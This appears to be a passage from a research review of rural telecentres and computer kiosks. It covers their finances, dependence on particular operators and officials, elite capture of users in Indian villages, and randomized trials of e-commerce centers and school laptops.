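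The kinds of kiosk that most consistently lasted fit this explanation. Apart from centers that handled government paperwork, they were computer schools, ordinary internet cafés and photo shops. Villagers would pay well for wedding pictures, and for portraits with artificial backgrounds or religious themes. A year-long study of 300 kiosks in the n-Logue and Drishtee franchises, summarized in the Indian magazine eGov, similarly found that most worked like cybercafés, gaming rooms or computer schools. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Toyama, Kiri and colleagues surveyed the same two franchises in *PC Kiosk Trends in Rural India*, and Kuriyan and Toyama's review draws on that work.

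Some projects tried to avoid charging for each use, because villagers balked at paying Rs 10 to look up jobs they might not get when they could ask around or go to town. In Karnataka, an NGO offered families a yearly membership that included accident insurance, and 200 of the 600 families in one village joined. If each paid Rs 120, the center received Rs 24,000 a year, or Rs 2,000 a month, before paying for the insurance. That was at most a third of what a main Rural E-seva kiosk cost to run. In Warana, in Maharashtra, a sugarcane cooperative covered the whole cost of its village kiosks from members' dues. Farmers there told researchers they would stop using the kiosks if each visit cost even a few rupees, although they were already paying for them through their dues.

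Björn Wellenius of the World Bank, cited in Kumar (2004), argued that telecentres in poor rural places might never support themselves commercially after their initial public funding ran out. The field studies mostly support this. Operators could sometimes make a living in such places, but usually by serving the people who least needed a subsidized center.

### Repairs and connections

Benjamin found that repair companies charged a lot to visit a rural center, if they would come at all. Some suppliers did not honor warranties in remote areas, and taking a computer to town was slow and expensive. The agency had made this worse by signing the equipment contracts itself to get bulk discounts. Managers therefore had no contract with the supplier and could only call the agency when something broke.

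Vodacom's phone shops were much easier to run than multipurpose centers. Someone could learn to run one in an hour and had a single company to call when anything went wrong. A multipurpose center depended on a phone company, a computer supplier, a copier supplier and an internet provider, and it lost customers when any of them failed.

Akshaya's problem was its internet connections. When one of Parthasarathy's researchers visited in 2004, only 200 of the roughly 600 centers had connections at the agreed price, and the centers still could not offer the planned government services. In November of that year, Kerala's IT secretary replied that upgrades had given more than 350 centers reasonable connections. She added that 93 centers had begun taking bill payments and had handled about 8,000, an average of 86 per center.

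Operators in the study that eGov summarized believed that a kiosk could cover its costs with better connections, reliable technical support and more useful local services. Kuriyan and Toyama are less sympathetic, noting that the less successful operators were often the ones who complained about the connection, while successful ones found ways around it. That is not very strong evidence against the complaints, since an operator with a worse connection has more to complain about and is also more likely to fail. Best and Kumar's finding that kiosks lasted longer where operators were satisfied with n-Logue's support fits either view.

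The Warana cooperative put computers in 53 villages at a cost of about $500,000, mainly to give farmers crop prices and expert advice, which they did not use. It kept the kiosks to tell farmers about their sugarcane deliveries and payments, but considered shutting them down as repair bills grew. Kuriyan and Toyama's group replaced the computers in seven villages with mobile phones that sent and received the same information by text message. After six months the new system was cheaper and quicker, and farmers preferred it. This was a single trial by the people who designed the phone system, and it worked because the messages were short.

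### Depending on one person

Kuriyan and Toyama concluded that a kiosk's success depended most on its operator. Almost all the successful kiosks belonged to energetic, enterprising people or groups who stood out in their communities. Many had studied in a larger town, kept contacts there and liked tinkering with computers. Less successful operators tended to expect a computer to bring in business by itself.

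Benjamin reached the same conclusion about managers in South Africa, but hindsight and missing cases may have biased both judgments. Researchers who already know which kiosks succeeded will easily see energy and initiative in the people who run them. An equally energetic operator in a village with no demand may have closed his kiosk before anyone came to interview him.

Kendall and Singh's revenue data offer a partial check. They found that the kiosk's location and the operator's age and caste affected revenue, while the operator's gender and education did not, so a college education, at least, does not seem to have been essential. Parthasarathy and colleagues thought caste played no part in a Rural E-seva kiosk's success, because a high-earning and a low-earning kiosk both belonged to a scheme for the lowest castes. Kendall and Singh's contrary finding is better evidence because it draws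 on 74 kiosks rather than two, but they measured revenue, not profit, and over only six months.

Sponsors did not always choose the kind of operator they wanted. According to Down To Earth's *How enabling is ICT*, a state agriculture department in India agreed to pay half the Rs 52,000 cost of equipment for the first 20 n-Logue kiosks in one area, and chose the recipients itself. An official told the magazine that the money should have gone to people such as unemployed young villagers, who would have had a stake in making a kiosk work. Barely three or four of the kiosks were operating. South African centers had trouble keeping good staff, who often left for better-paid jobs once trained.

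Whole projects could depend on one official in the same way. In India, that official was usually the District Collector, the civil servant in charge of a district. Rural E-seva began in 2002 under Collector Sanjay Jaju, who got it running in about two months. His administration arranged loans, training and space in government buildings, and he could see online which officials were delaying an application. Villagers got certificates in about three days without paying a bribe, and by September 2004 the kiosks had issued 280,212 of them.

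Some local officials resented the system because they had lost the bribes. One operator said he gave office staff Rs 100 a week or a month to keep them happy. The operators had no formal agreement with the government, and Parthasarathy and colleagues doubted that the government services would continue after Jaju left.

Something like this had already happened in Sirsa, in the state of Haryana, where Drishtee's kiosks relied entirely on government services. These stopped by 2003, after two years. Drishtee's chief executive, Satyan Mishra, said that the Collector had changed and that the district's offices could not handle the flood of applications. Drishtee then launched commercial kiosks in Assam that sold computer lessons, photography and insurance. Mishra said some operators there earned Rs 3,500 to Rs 5,000 a month. The company had become less dependent on officials by shifting toward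 services that better-off customers would buy.

### Services that needed more than a kiosk

Kenneth Keniston's *Notes on Sustainability* describes the vision behind many of these projects, in which a kiosk in a poor village leads to better health, less corruption and fair crop prices. Most of these benefits depend on people, goods and transport outside the kiosk.

Telemedicine, for example, lets a patient talk to a doctor by video, but somebody has to pay the doctor, the patient has to trust him, and the drugs have to reach the village. A patient who needs surgery still has to get to a hospital. Kuriyan and Toyama found the same difficulty with other services. A farmer gains nothing from knowing that prices are higher in another town if he can't get his crop there. A website for village crafts soon loses its buyers without quality control and reliable delivery. Kuriyan and Toyama thought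 that villagers did lack information, but that other problems held them back more.

A failure in one part of a service could also damage the rest. Ratan and Bailur (2007) cite research on crop advice that companies did not update regularly, kiosk owners did not promote because it made no money, and farmers did not trust. Each group was behaving sensibly, and the companies, for example, had little reason to update advice that nobody read.

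The e-Choupal kiosks avoided this because the India Tobacco Company also set up modern weighing stations where farmers could sell their crops and get paid on the spot. Kuriyan and Toyama thought the kiosks served mainly to advertise those stations, and that computing itself contributed almost nothing.

These problems help explain a disagreement about how many services a kiosk should offer. When early kiosks earned too little, many agencies told operators to offer a "bouquet" of services, each bringing in a small amount. Kuriyan and Toyama thought this was a mistake, partly because farmers may not go for advice to a place where children play games. They found that successful kiosks tended to concentrate on one kind of service. Parthasarathy and colleagues, and Benjamin, thought the better centers kept adding services. Both views can be right, because a kiosk with a printer can add photocopying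 or passport photos at little cost, while a medical service requires a doctor.

### A radio station and its listeners

Namma Dhwani was a community radio station and computer center in Budikote, a village of about 3,000 people in Karnataka. It opened in 2002 with money from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. Before it opened, organizers asked residents what they wanted and recorded requests for information about crops, market prices and health. The station therefore broadcast talks on medicinal plants, sanitation and road upkeep.

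Ratan and Bailur describe the case under the name "Our Voices". Their six months of fieldwork in 2006 and 2007 covered more than 200 people through interviews and observation. The findings contradicted case studies and conference papers that had presented the center as a success. Organizers had phased out the station's radio sets, in part because villagers took them to the fields and listened to commercial stations. Some listeners took down one of the station's loudspeakers in protest and used it in a religious procession. The NGO's staff said that people there were ignorant and uninterested in their own development, and moved the loudspeaker to another village.

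The project manager said that if residents chose the programs, the station would broadcast only music, and "we can't justify all this equipment to play music all day". At one point the staff agreed to play villagers' songs if they first took part in a program about road management. The manager also said surveys were useless because residents claimed to have listened even when they had not. The original consultation probably had the same flaw, because people have good reason to be polite when a visiting organization asks what they would like from a center it already plans to build.

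Kuriyan and Toyama add that the funder had made its money conditional on community participation, with a strong development agenda. When residents took part, most wanted Tamil-language music, and the audience for everything else shrank. The funding ended in 2004. By 2007 the people making the development programs were also their audience, and they scheduled the programs between music and quiz shows.

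Ratan and Bailur set out the listener's choice as a simple inequality. A person will pick a useful service over entertainment only if

(*y*ₓ × *p*) / (1 + *d*) > *y*ₑ

where *y*ₓ is what the useful information would be worth if it led to a real gain, *p* is the chance that it does, *d* is how heavily the person discounts the future, and *y*ₑ is the immediate pleasure of the entertainment. Suppose advice on a new seed could earn a farmer Rs 1,000 next season, but he has only a 2 percent chance of getting the seed, the water and a buyer. The advice is then worth Rs 20 on average. If *d* is 0.25, this comes to Rs 16 today, and a farmer who values an evening's film at Rs 20 will watch the film. Louder or more frequent broadcasts would not change his mind. A seed shop in the village might, because it would raise *p*.

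Ratan and Bailur see this as a reason to question paternalism, and ask why the funder should not have respected a wish for music. But villagers could already hear music on commercial radio, and the village eventually received 80 cable television channels, so a subsidized music station would have added very little. A stronger criticism is that the organizers kept supplying information even though residents had told researchers they would rather have a factory, perhaps one to process fruit from the local tamarind trees.

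Some families did pay for computer lessons. Laborers who earned Rs 40 to Rs 50 a day spent as much as Rs 1,500, at least 30 days' wages, on a three-month course for a son or daughter, hoping it would lead to a steadier job than farm work. Many others in the village saw little point in the course because they expected employers to turn down "village folk."

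## Who used and controlled the centers

The laborers in Budikote who spent a month's wages on a child's computer course were unusual customers. Kuriyan and Toyama found that kiosks run as ordinary businesses drew mostly students, educated young people without jobs and richer village families. Most users were men who had finished high school or university, and many already knew how to use a word processor.

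A list of users is not enough to establish elite capture, because it leaves out everyone who stayed away. If most of a village is young and educated, a kiosk used mostly by educated young people may be serving the village well. To identify elite capture, researchers also need to know who lives in the village, and around Melur they had that information.

### The users of five kiosks

Kumar and Best surveyed 132 users of five SARI kiosks in the summer of 2003, before most of the private kiosks there closed. The five had been open for 10 to 18 months. Graduate students interviewed everyone listed in the operators' records as having visited in May. Kumar and Best could compare these users with their neighbors using the census and a household survey by SARI's own staff.

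Only about 5 percent of residents had ever used a kiosk, ranging from 3 to 14 percent by village. The share of households with a user was higher, at 11 to 26 percent in the four villages with reliable figures.

The average user was 19 years old. Most female users were girls taking computer lessons, which families thought worth paying for. Kumar and Best attribute the absence of older women to their lack of control over household money and a general belief that the kiosks had little to offer them. Kuriyan and Toyama add that women were under pressure to stay at home and that kiosks were often enclosed rooms run by men.

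The simplest way to measure capture is to divide a group's share of the users by its share of the village. A ratio of 1 means that the group used the kiosk in proportion to its numbers. Households with a two-wheeler, usually a scooter, made up 21.0 percent of all households but accounted for 41.7 percent of users, a ratio of 1.99.

| Group | Share of users | Share of village | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
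| Household has a telephone | 17.6% | 5.8% | 3.03 |
| Household has a two-wheeler | 41.7% | 21.0% | 1.99 |
| Male | 74.2% | 50.2% | 1.48 |
| Under 30 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 1.30 |
| Scheduled castes and tribes | 23.4% | 28.4% | 0.82 |
| Muslim or Christian | 3.0% | 6.7% | 0.45 |
| Household has a thatched house | 9.1% | 23.3% | 0.39 |
| Illiterate | 4.5% | 30.3% | 0.15 |

"Scheduled castes and tribes" is India's official term for the groups traditionally at the bottom of the social order, called "low-caste" here for short.

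The ratio of 1.99 understates the gap between people from scooter-owning households and everyone else, because the village average includes the owners. People from households without a scooter made up 58.3 percent of users and 79.0 percent of the village, a ratio of 0.74. Dividing 1.99 by 0.74 shows that people from scooter-owning households were about 2.7 times as likely to use the kiosk as other villagers.

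But few people in either group used the kiosk. If 5 percent of all residents had been to it, these ratios imply that roughly 10 percent of people in the better-off, scooter-owning households had gone, and 4 percent of the rest.

Age partly explains the literacy gap. Young people in rural India had more schooling than their grandparents, so a group of teenagers would include few illiterate people whatever their family backgrounds. But age does not explain scooter ownership, or why under 10 percent of the users' household heads were illiterate. May falls in the school holidays in Tamil Nadu, so students may have come more often than at other times, although Kumar and Best had no reason to think the month was unusual.

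### Kiosks that reached low-caste and poor villagers

On the combined figures, low-caste villagers were only slightly underrepresented. This is misleading, because almost all of them came from two villages.

| Village | Low-caste share of users | Low-caste share of village | Ratio | Users with household income of Rs 1,000 a month or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidaripatti | 61.1% | 21.4% | 2.86 | 20.0% |
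| Keelaiyur | 65.0% | 25.1% | 2.59 | 22.2% |
| Thiruvadavur | 7.7% | 18.6% | 0.41 | 15.4% |
| Thaniyamangalam | 10.3% | 47.3% | 0.22 | 33.3% |
| Ulagapitchampatti | 2.9% | 23.6% | 0.12 | 78.8% |

Of the 30 low-caste users in the survey, 24 used the kiosks in Keelaiyur and Kidaripatti. Both kiosks were close to low-caste homes, and both operators had made a special effort to invite those families. The operator in Thiruvadavur said she had tried just as hard, but the families lived far from her kiosk and few came. Kumar and Best concluded that location mattered more than outreach. That is probably right, although it rests largely on the account of one operator, who had an obvious reason to say she had tried.

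Canvassing did work in Ulagapitchampatti, where the operator went to every section of the village. More than three quarters of the users there reported a household income of Rs 1,000 a month (about $22) or less. They were also older, averaging 26 years old. Five of the 35 were illiterate, compared with one of the 97 users in the other four villages.

These users may not have been quite as poor as they said. Nearly half of their households owned a two-wheeler, compared with 18 percent of the village, which is hard to reconcile with an income of $22 a month. On most other measures, such as phones, electricity and thatched roofs, they resembled their neighbors. Kumar and Best had no reliable income figures for the villages as a whole, but these comparisons suggest that this kiosk's users were about as well off as the rest of the village. They were still much more representative than users of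 the kiosk in Thaniyamangalam, where 42 percent had a telephone at home, compared with 3 percent of the village.

The operator who reached the poor did not reach the low castes, who made up 24 percent of the village but only one of the 35 users. In Kidaripatti, the kiosk was near low-caste homes, which removed one barrier, and most users were low-caste. Other barriers remained. None of the 20 users were illiterate, though 39 percent of the village was. Half of the users owned a two-wheeler, about five times the village rate, and 18 were male. Muslims and Christians made up 19 percent of the village, but none of them used the kiosk.

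These findings come from five villages that the researchers chose deliberately, with 20 to 35 users in each. The caste differences are large enough to be credible despite the small numbers, but it is unknown how often a well-placed kiosk would do the same elsewhere.

Some charities reached excluded groups more systematically. Kuriyan and Toyama describe projects meant to serve women, low-caste villagers or the very poor. These projects made the service free, recruited from the group they wanted to reach, and sometimes restricted other people's access so that more powerful neighbors would not push the intended users out. This took constant supervision, and almost all such kiosks depended on outside money.

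### Who ran the kiosks and where they stood

The computer, the subsidized loan, the job of running the center and the choice of its neighborhood can all go to better-off people, even when visitors come from every group. Kuriyan and Toyama found that where a kiosk handled government paperwork well, its operator became a go-between for customers of every caste and income. The e-Choupal kiosks favored better-off operators by design. The India Tobacco Company scored candidates on their standing in the village, education and family support, then held a public ceremony so that neighbors would expect the chosen farmer to do the job well. A farmer with standing could win customers' trust, but the commissions went to someone who was already doing well.

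Who owns a center also affects who uses it. Castes in the SARI villages mostly lived in separate neighborhoods, and operators mainly influenced people from their own community. Kumar and Best therefore thought that a kiosk in an upper-caste hamlet needed a champion among the low castes, not just a more enthusiastic operator.

Researchers have written more about control of Gyandoot, in Madhya Pradesh, than of any other project. The administration of Dhar district launched it in January 2000 as a network of village computer kiosks. Dhar had 1.7 million people, 60 percent of them below the poverty line, according to a World Bank summary quoted in Emergic's *Tech Talk* (2003). Officials met with villagers while designing the network. The kiosks offered crop prices, land records, income and caste certificates, matrimonial notices, and a way to file complaints.

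The Communication Initiative's *Gyandoot* describes 21 kiosks at the headquarters of administrative blocks, in bazaars, in villages and at bus depots. These sites made sense for a business, but a kiosk at a block headquarters or bazaar is most convenient for people who already go there to trade or deal with officials.

The district won international praise for the project, but the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad's *Evaluation of Gyandoot* (2003) was much less favorable. Each kiosk had cost Rs 75,000 and earned an average of Rs 150 a month, so fees would have taken about 42 years to repay the equipment even if the operator had no other expenses. The evaluators could not find many of the recorded users, and a number of kiosks were closed during the week of the study. They concluded that Gyandoot had not attracted the rural poor, even those who needed something from the government.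 This was partly because other channels worked better; schools, for example, were already issuing caste certificates.

The operators seemed to have gained more than anyone else. Poorer villagers saw them as having easy access to the district administration, which gave the operators new importance. Users reported less harassment by officials, but they still paid bribes to speed things up, and the bribes grew somewhat larger.

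Crop prices were probably the most popular service. The evaluators found that only middlemen and educated farmers with medium or large holdings benefited from it. Anyone could learn that the price was higher this week in another market, but only a farmer who could afford to wait or take a risk could do much about it. Some of these farmers lost money because the prices were out of date. The evaluators asked why the district was paying for computers to serve people who were not poor when radio could broadcast the same prices cheaply.

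Cecchini and Raina (2004), in *Electronic Government and the Rural Poor*, drew on two surveys of the project and reported high satisfaction, low use and a failure to reach the poorest. Their agreement with the evaluation is weaker support because Raina worked at the same institute as the evaluators. The high satisfaction is also compatible with the evaluators' harsher findings, since most villagers who found the service useless had never gone or had stopped going.

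In *Decrypting E-Governance*, T. T. Sreekumar treats the project as a struggle over power. He argues that putting government services online is more than an administrative improvement, because social groups contest how the system develops and who benefits. He goes further in *ICTs and Development in India*, his book on such projects, claiming that the way people controlled the technology reinforced existing divisions and sometimes created new ones. The Gyandoot operators fit this claim reasonably well, because villagers who used to depend on a clerk now also depended on the operator who could reach the clerk.

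A chapter of the same book, *Cyber-Kiosks and Dilemmas of Social Inclusion* (2011), concludes that information technology had not by itself profoundly transformed marginalized communities. That is true, but a project could fall short of this demanding standard and still save many people a day's trip to a government office. A doctoral thesis, *Evaluation information and communication technology (ICT) projects*, examined the more modest question of whether the projects widened people's choices. Based on ethnographic fieldwork at Gyandoot and two other government projects, it found that opportunities differed greatly by caste, gender and land ownership.

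A center's location is easier to change than its ownership. Kuriyan and Toyama suggested putting kiosks in schools, post offices and railway stations, which people of every caste already used. The Azim Premji Foundation, a charity working with more than 13,000 school computer centers, found that local young people could make a modest living by running the centers as kiosks outside school hours. Village council offices were another option, but the researchers warned that they could intimidate visitors and get caught up in party politics.

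### What people did at the computers

Kuriyan and Toyama's group installed logging software at 13 kiosks and surveyed users. At some kiosks that offered a full range of services, uses related to development, government, farming and health together made up less than 10 percent of the total. People there used digital photography, desktop publishing and games far more. Customers at the kiosks that had turned into internet cafés also came for music and pornography.

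This is better evidence than interviews, because few users will tell an interviewer that they looked at pornography. It also contradicts the many project brochures that show farmers looking up prices and patients consulting doctors. But an activity's share of use is a poor measure of its value. Someone who plays games for an hour every week and spends 15 minutes a year getting a certificate spends about half of one percent of their computer time on the certificate, yet it may have saved them a day's wages and a bribe.

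Sey and colleagues distinguish routine uses, such as email, from episodic ones, such as looking for a job, and argue that the two can't be meaningfully compared by frequency. The better measure is how many villagers used a health or government service at least once when they needed it, which can't be determined from a log of computer time.

Low use can also reflect a lack of available services. At the SARI kiosks, government services went well for over a year, then collapsed after the two officials who had championed them moved to other posts. Kuriyan and Toyama found relatively high use of development services where kiosks regularly offered and marketed them, though even there demand for other things was often greater.

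### Five thousand users in five countries

For the five-year Global Impact Study, the largest survey of users, Sey and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 users in each of five countries. They also surveyed non-users, many of whom had previously used a venue. More than twice as many users came because they had no internet access elsewhere as came because they had no computer.

The ratio from Melur can also be calculated for home internet access. In Brazil, 40 percent of users had a connection at home, compared with 24 percent of the country in 2009, a ratio of 1.7. In Ghana, about a quarter of users had one. The researchers put home access in the study's three least connected countries, which included Ghana, at 3 to 6 percent of the population, so the ratio there was at least 4. Some of this reflects geography, because both venues and home connections cluster in cities. Still, the venues did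 not serve only people who had no other access. Users with a connection at home said they came for reasons such as faster connections, better equipment, help from staff and the company of other people.

Forty percent of users said they had learned their computer skills mainly at a public venue, and 50 percent said the same of their internet skills. More than half reported benefits in keeping up with family and friends, meeting people, education, saving time and finding services that could help them get work. Between 25 and 40 percent reported benefits in income, government services and sending money to relatives or receiving it from them. Between 10 and 20 percent complained about the money or time they spent.

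Some people also benefited without visiting a center themselves. Ten percent of non-users had asked someone to use a venue for them, and 68 percent said that use by family or friends had done them some good, most often by keeping them in touch. For a village woman whose son emails his brother abroad, this may be most of what a center has to offer. Visitor counts leave her out, so they can overstate how far the benefits were captured. But few non-users had asked anyone to use a venue for them, and it is easy to agree that a relative's internet use has been a good thing.

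Venues differed in whom they served. Libraries and telecentres were six times as likely as cybercafés to offer training on site, and the researchers thought they were more welcoming to women. In Bangladesh, where telecentres were most important, nearly half of users asked staff for help on most or all visits. Those users would probably have struggled in a cybercafé where the staff gave little help.

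The percentages need some discounting. The researchers measured the size of an effect by how many people reported it, so a user whose income doubled counts the same as one who once saved a bus fare. Over 90 percent of users said they had achieved their goals, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether those users were right.

The interviewers could also visit only venues that were still open. Suppose that 100 people try a telecentre, 60 find it useless and never return, and 36 of the 40 who stay say that it helped them. An interviewer there would report 90 percent satisfaction, although only 36 percent of the people who tried it were satisfied. If the telecentre had closed, as many did, the interviewer would not have gone there at all. The survey of non-users partly corrects this, because most former users had left for a connection of their own rather than out of disappointment.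 But it does not cover the customers of centers that closed before the researchers made their lists.

### Games and chat

People often used these venues to talk to friends and play games. The Global Impact Study found that communication and leisure were the most common uses, both by number of users and by frequency. Many funders saw these uses as wasteful.

Sey and colleagues defended games and chat as computer practice and a way to keep up useful contacts. They advised funders to support these uses and venues to relax their rules against them. Their case is plausible, but they are more confident in their recommendations than in their findings. In the findings, they write that playing games "may build important computer skills", but in the recommendations they write that these uses "in fact build skills". Their evidence is largely what users said about themselves, and people who play games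 at the centers have good reason to call it practice. Experiments with a comparison group would be needed to show whether the skills lead to better grades or jobs.

*ICT for Development and Commerce*, a study of 10 internet cafés and 12 rural kiosks in western India, questions whether use for "development" and use for "commerce" are mutually exclusive, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative. Fees from people playing games, for example, help keep computers available for others to apply for jobs.

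Kuriyan and Toyama were torn over which services the centers should offer. They thought insisting on services that planners considered good for people wasted money when nobody used them, but offering whatever villagers asked for could mean exploiting human weaknesses for profit. They said the choice depended partly on what development is for, which more data would not settle.

Part of the disagreement, however, is practical and depends on how full the center is. A game on an otherwise idle computer costs the funder a little electricity and brings in a fee. But if a student is waiting to finish an application on the only working machine, the game keeps the student from using what the donor paid for. Many rural centers had few customers and many idle hours, so banning games there would have saved very little. Reserving a few hours for other work makes more sense in a crowded town center. Neither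 case shows that a donor should fund a place to play games where a cybercafé already provides one.

### Does technology enlarge the advantages people already have?

Kentaro Toyama, who edited the kiosk review with Kuriyan, later drew on experiences like these to develop the amplification thesis, the claim that technology enlarges the abilities and advantages people already have but does not substitute for missing ones. In Toyama's account, better-off people have more access to a technology, can do more with it because of their education and connections, and often want to use it in ways that increase their lead. Giving everyone the same machine removes only part of the advantage in access and leaves the other two in place.

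Suppose one villager earns Rs 1,000 a month and another Rs 4,000. If a kiosk added Rs 200 to each income, the gap would stay at Rs 3,000, and the poorer villager would gain proportionately more. If it raised each income by 10 percent, the poorer villager would gain Rs 100 and the richer one Rs 400, widening the gap to Rs 3,300. Toyama expects technology to work more like the percentage increase, so a laborer with no crop to sell would gain nothing from crop price information.

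Gyandoot's price service closely fits this idea. The kiosk gave everyone the same information, but the farmers who gained were those with enough land and money to act on it. Kuriyan and Toyama had described an early form of the idea in their kiosk review, writing that computers flourish mostly where there are good roads, trust between buyers and sellers, and trained people.

The SARI exceptions are harder to explain with Toyama's thesis. If technology simply followed existing advantage, low-caste villagers would not have been the majority of users in two villages where they were only 21 and 25 percent of the population. Toyama could reply that those kiosks amplified the intentions of operators who wanted to include them. That is fair, but it makes the thesis very hard to test, because any result can then be attributed to somebody's intentions. Choosing the site also took little effort by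 the standards of development projects, since it only meant putting the kiosk near one set of houses rather than another.

Inexpensive measures such as siting may change who visits a center, but not what visitors are able to do there. Kidaripatti is consistent with this, since low-caste villagers came but illiterate ones did not. Ulagapitchampatti is a partial exception, because the operator canvassed and brought in five people who could not read. They made up 14 percent of users, while 29 percent of the village was illiterate, so the operator closed part of the gap. The survey does not cover how much those five gained from their visits.

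Kumar and Best explained the same pattern with Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread. Rogers found that the first people to adopt something new are usually richer and better educated than those who follow. On this view, a survey taken after 18 months covers an early stage, and use may even out later, although Rogers also expected the spread of innovations to widen inequality. When Kumar and Best returned in July 2005, the kiosks were still drawing mainly better-off villagers. They thought the private kiosks ran out of money mainly because they had failed to reach a wider group. Two more years is a short time for a technology to spread, but a kiosk that closes after three or four years can't reach people who would have adopted it later.

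One result from the Global Impact Study points against amplification. In several cases, users with less income and schooling were more likely than other users to credit public venues with giving them access or skills. Sey and colleagues also found that disadvantaged users' experiences inside the venues were mostly as good as other users'. This suggests that poorer people who used the venues benefited from them. But the researchers asked users where they had learned their skills, not how much they had learned. A laborer's daughter who learned at a telecentre because she had nowhere else to go would credit it with her skills, even if she learned half as much as a teacher's son who learned at home.

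## Experiments that gave people computers and internet access

Users in the Global Impact Study could say where they had learned to use a computer, but nobody knew what they would have learned without the venue. Estimating that takes a comparison group of similar people without access. Suppose a kiosk's customers earn 12 percent more after three years, while their neighbors earn 10 percent more. Most of the customers' increase then came from something other than the kiosk, perhaps good harvests. Even the remaining 2 points might reflect other differences between the two groups, since kiosk customers around Melur were younger and richer than their neighbors.

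A randomized trial removes this second problem by assigning access by lottery. With enough people, those who get access and those who don't will be alike on average in income, schooling and ambition, so a later gap too large to be luck must come from the access. Where there was no lottery, economists look for something that worked like one, such as an income cutoff or the date when an internet cable reached the coast. The results of these studies depend on assumptions that other researchers can dispute.

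Education researchers usually report gaps in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. A gain of 0.1 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of about 54 percent of it.

### Trials that came close to a telecentre

No randomized trial appears to have opened ordinary telecentres in some communities and not in others, then compared incomes, schooling or health. In 2015, Colombia's government paid for an evaluation of its rural internet kiosks and urban centers, but the consultants randomized only the support that families in a separate home internet program received, according to *Evaluación de Impacto de las iniciativas Kioscos (KVD) y Puntos (PVD)* (2015), from the country's technology ministry, MinTIC. To evaluate the kiosks and centers, they compared people who had benefited from them with people who had not. *The Impacts of Community Telecenters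 in Rural Colombia* reports that few farmers used two other rural telecentres in the country and that the main effects were on the NGOs hosting them.

For a 2013 trial reported in *How Does Exposure To The Internet Affect Political Knowledge And Attitudes* (2016), Shi recruited 183 people in three villages in Guizhou, one of China's poorest provinces. The state had already built computer centers in two of the villages, but no villager had ever used them. At one, the person in charge had faked a sign-in sheet to show inspectors. At the other, Shi found dust on the tables and three computers that could not go online because their network cards were broken.

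Shi randomly assigned participants to read news online, use the internet for entertainment, or wait two or three months for training. She borrowed laptops, installed routers and taught people one at a time, starting with how to turn on the computer. Even so, only 58 percent of the news group and 57 percent of the entertainment group came at all. People told her they were busy, lived too far away or saw no need to learn.

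The news group answered 17 percent of questions about current events correctly before the trial and 45 percent afterward. Some of the questions had changed, so the comparison with the entertainment group, whose political knowledge did not rise, is better evidence. Neither group became more supportive of democratic values. The trial was tiny and lasted a few months. Shi was as much a part of the treatment as the computers, because nobody had come to the same rooms before she came to teach.

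The larger trial concerned online shopping. From 2014 to 2018, a Chinese e-commerce company working with the government reached more than 40,000 villages. It put a terminal in a central spot in each village, employed a manager to help people buy and sell, built warehouses, and paid to transport parcels between the village and the county's main town. Couture, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting the Countryside via E-Commerce*, chose 100 villages at random from 432 candidates, assigned 60 to receive the program and 40 to a comparison group, and surveyed households before and a year after.

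The program reached only 38 of the 60 villages (63 percent), mainly because some of the people offered the manager's job turned it down. It also reached 5 of the 40 comparison villages (13 percent). Because these shares differ by about 50 percentage points, Couture and colleagues roughly doubled the gap in outcomes between the two groups to estimate the program's effect where it operated.

About 14 percent of households used the new service, within the range that Kumar and Best found at the Melur kiosks. Couture and colleagues found no effect on farm or other income, hours worked, online selling or new businesses. Users saved about 5 percent on their retail shopping, or roughly RMB 37 a month for someone spending the average of RMB 732. Averaged over all households, the saving was less than 1 percent. Users tended to be younger and richer, though education made no clear difference. A household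 whose main earner was 25 gained about 1.5 percent on average, while one whose main earner was over 60 gained almost nothing.

The gains came from the 85 percent of villages that had no commercial parcel delivery before. In the other villages, the terminal and its paid manager had no detectable effect on how many people shopped this way. That suggests the delivery service produced most of the gains and the shared computer and helper contributed very little. This part of the evidence is weaker because the trial did not randomize which villages already had delivery, and only about 15 did. The villages already had internet service, and more than half of households owned a smartphone, so the trial is a better guide to opening a center today than to opening one in 2000.

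China's government had based its hopes on more than 3,000 "Taobao villages" known for selling goods online. The company's records for about 12,000 villages show how unusual those were. More than two years after the program arrived, the average village sent out about ten parcels a month, weighing 30 kilograms in total. Couture and colleagues estimated that these sales could have raised local income by at most 0.17 percent.

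### Computers for schoolchildren

Researchers have run more trials on children than on village centers, partly because schools are easy to assign at random. In Peru, the government gave laptops to rural primary schools through One Laptop per Child. In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017) compared 318 schools after 15 months. The program raised the number of computers from about one for every eight pupils to more than one each. Children used computers much more, at school and at home, but did no better in math or language. The researchers found some signs of better general reasoning but considered them inconclusive.

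Fifteen months may be too short for a new tool to change how a school teaches, so *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed 531 schools through ten years of official records. It found no significant effect on academic performance, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on enrolling in university. It found some evidence that children in the laptop schools progressed through the grades more slowly. An earlier version, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), reported significant harm to school completion, so the finding of harm is less settled than the lack of gains. Pupils became better at using computers, but teachers made little use of the laptops in class.

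Romania gave poor families a voucher toward buying a home computer. Ofer Malamud and Cristian Pop-Eleches compared families whose incomes fell just below the cutoff with families just above it. The two groups were almost equally poor, but only the first received vouchers. According to *Home Computers and Human Capital*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the voucher raised the chance of owning a computer by more than 50 percentage points. Children in voucher families got significantly lower grades in math, English and Romanian, but scored significantly higher on tests of computer skills and cognitive ability.

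The way the children spent their time probably explains why they became better at reasoning but worse at school. J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, notes that few of the Romanian children used the computer for homework and most played games. Malamud (2019) concluded that the effect depends on what children choose to do with the computer, and that parental supervision is important.

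In *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement*, Fairlie and Robinson (2013) held a lottery for free home computers among 1,123 pupils in grades 6 to 10 at 15 California schools. Computer ownership and use rose substantially. Grades, test scores, credits, attendance and discipline did not change, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest effects. J-PAL suggests that home computers were less of a novelty in California than in Romania, which might explain why they did no harm.

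### Internet connections for schools

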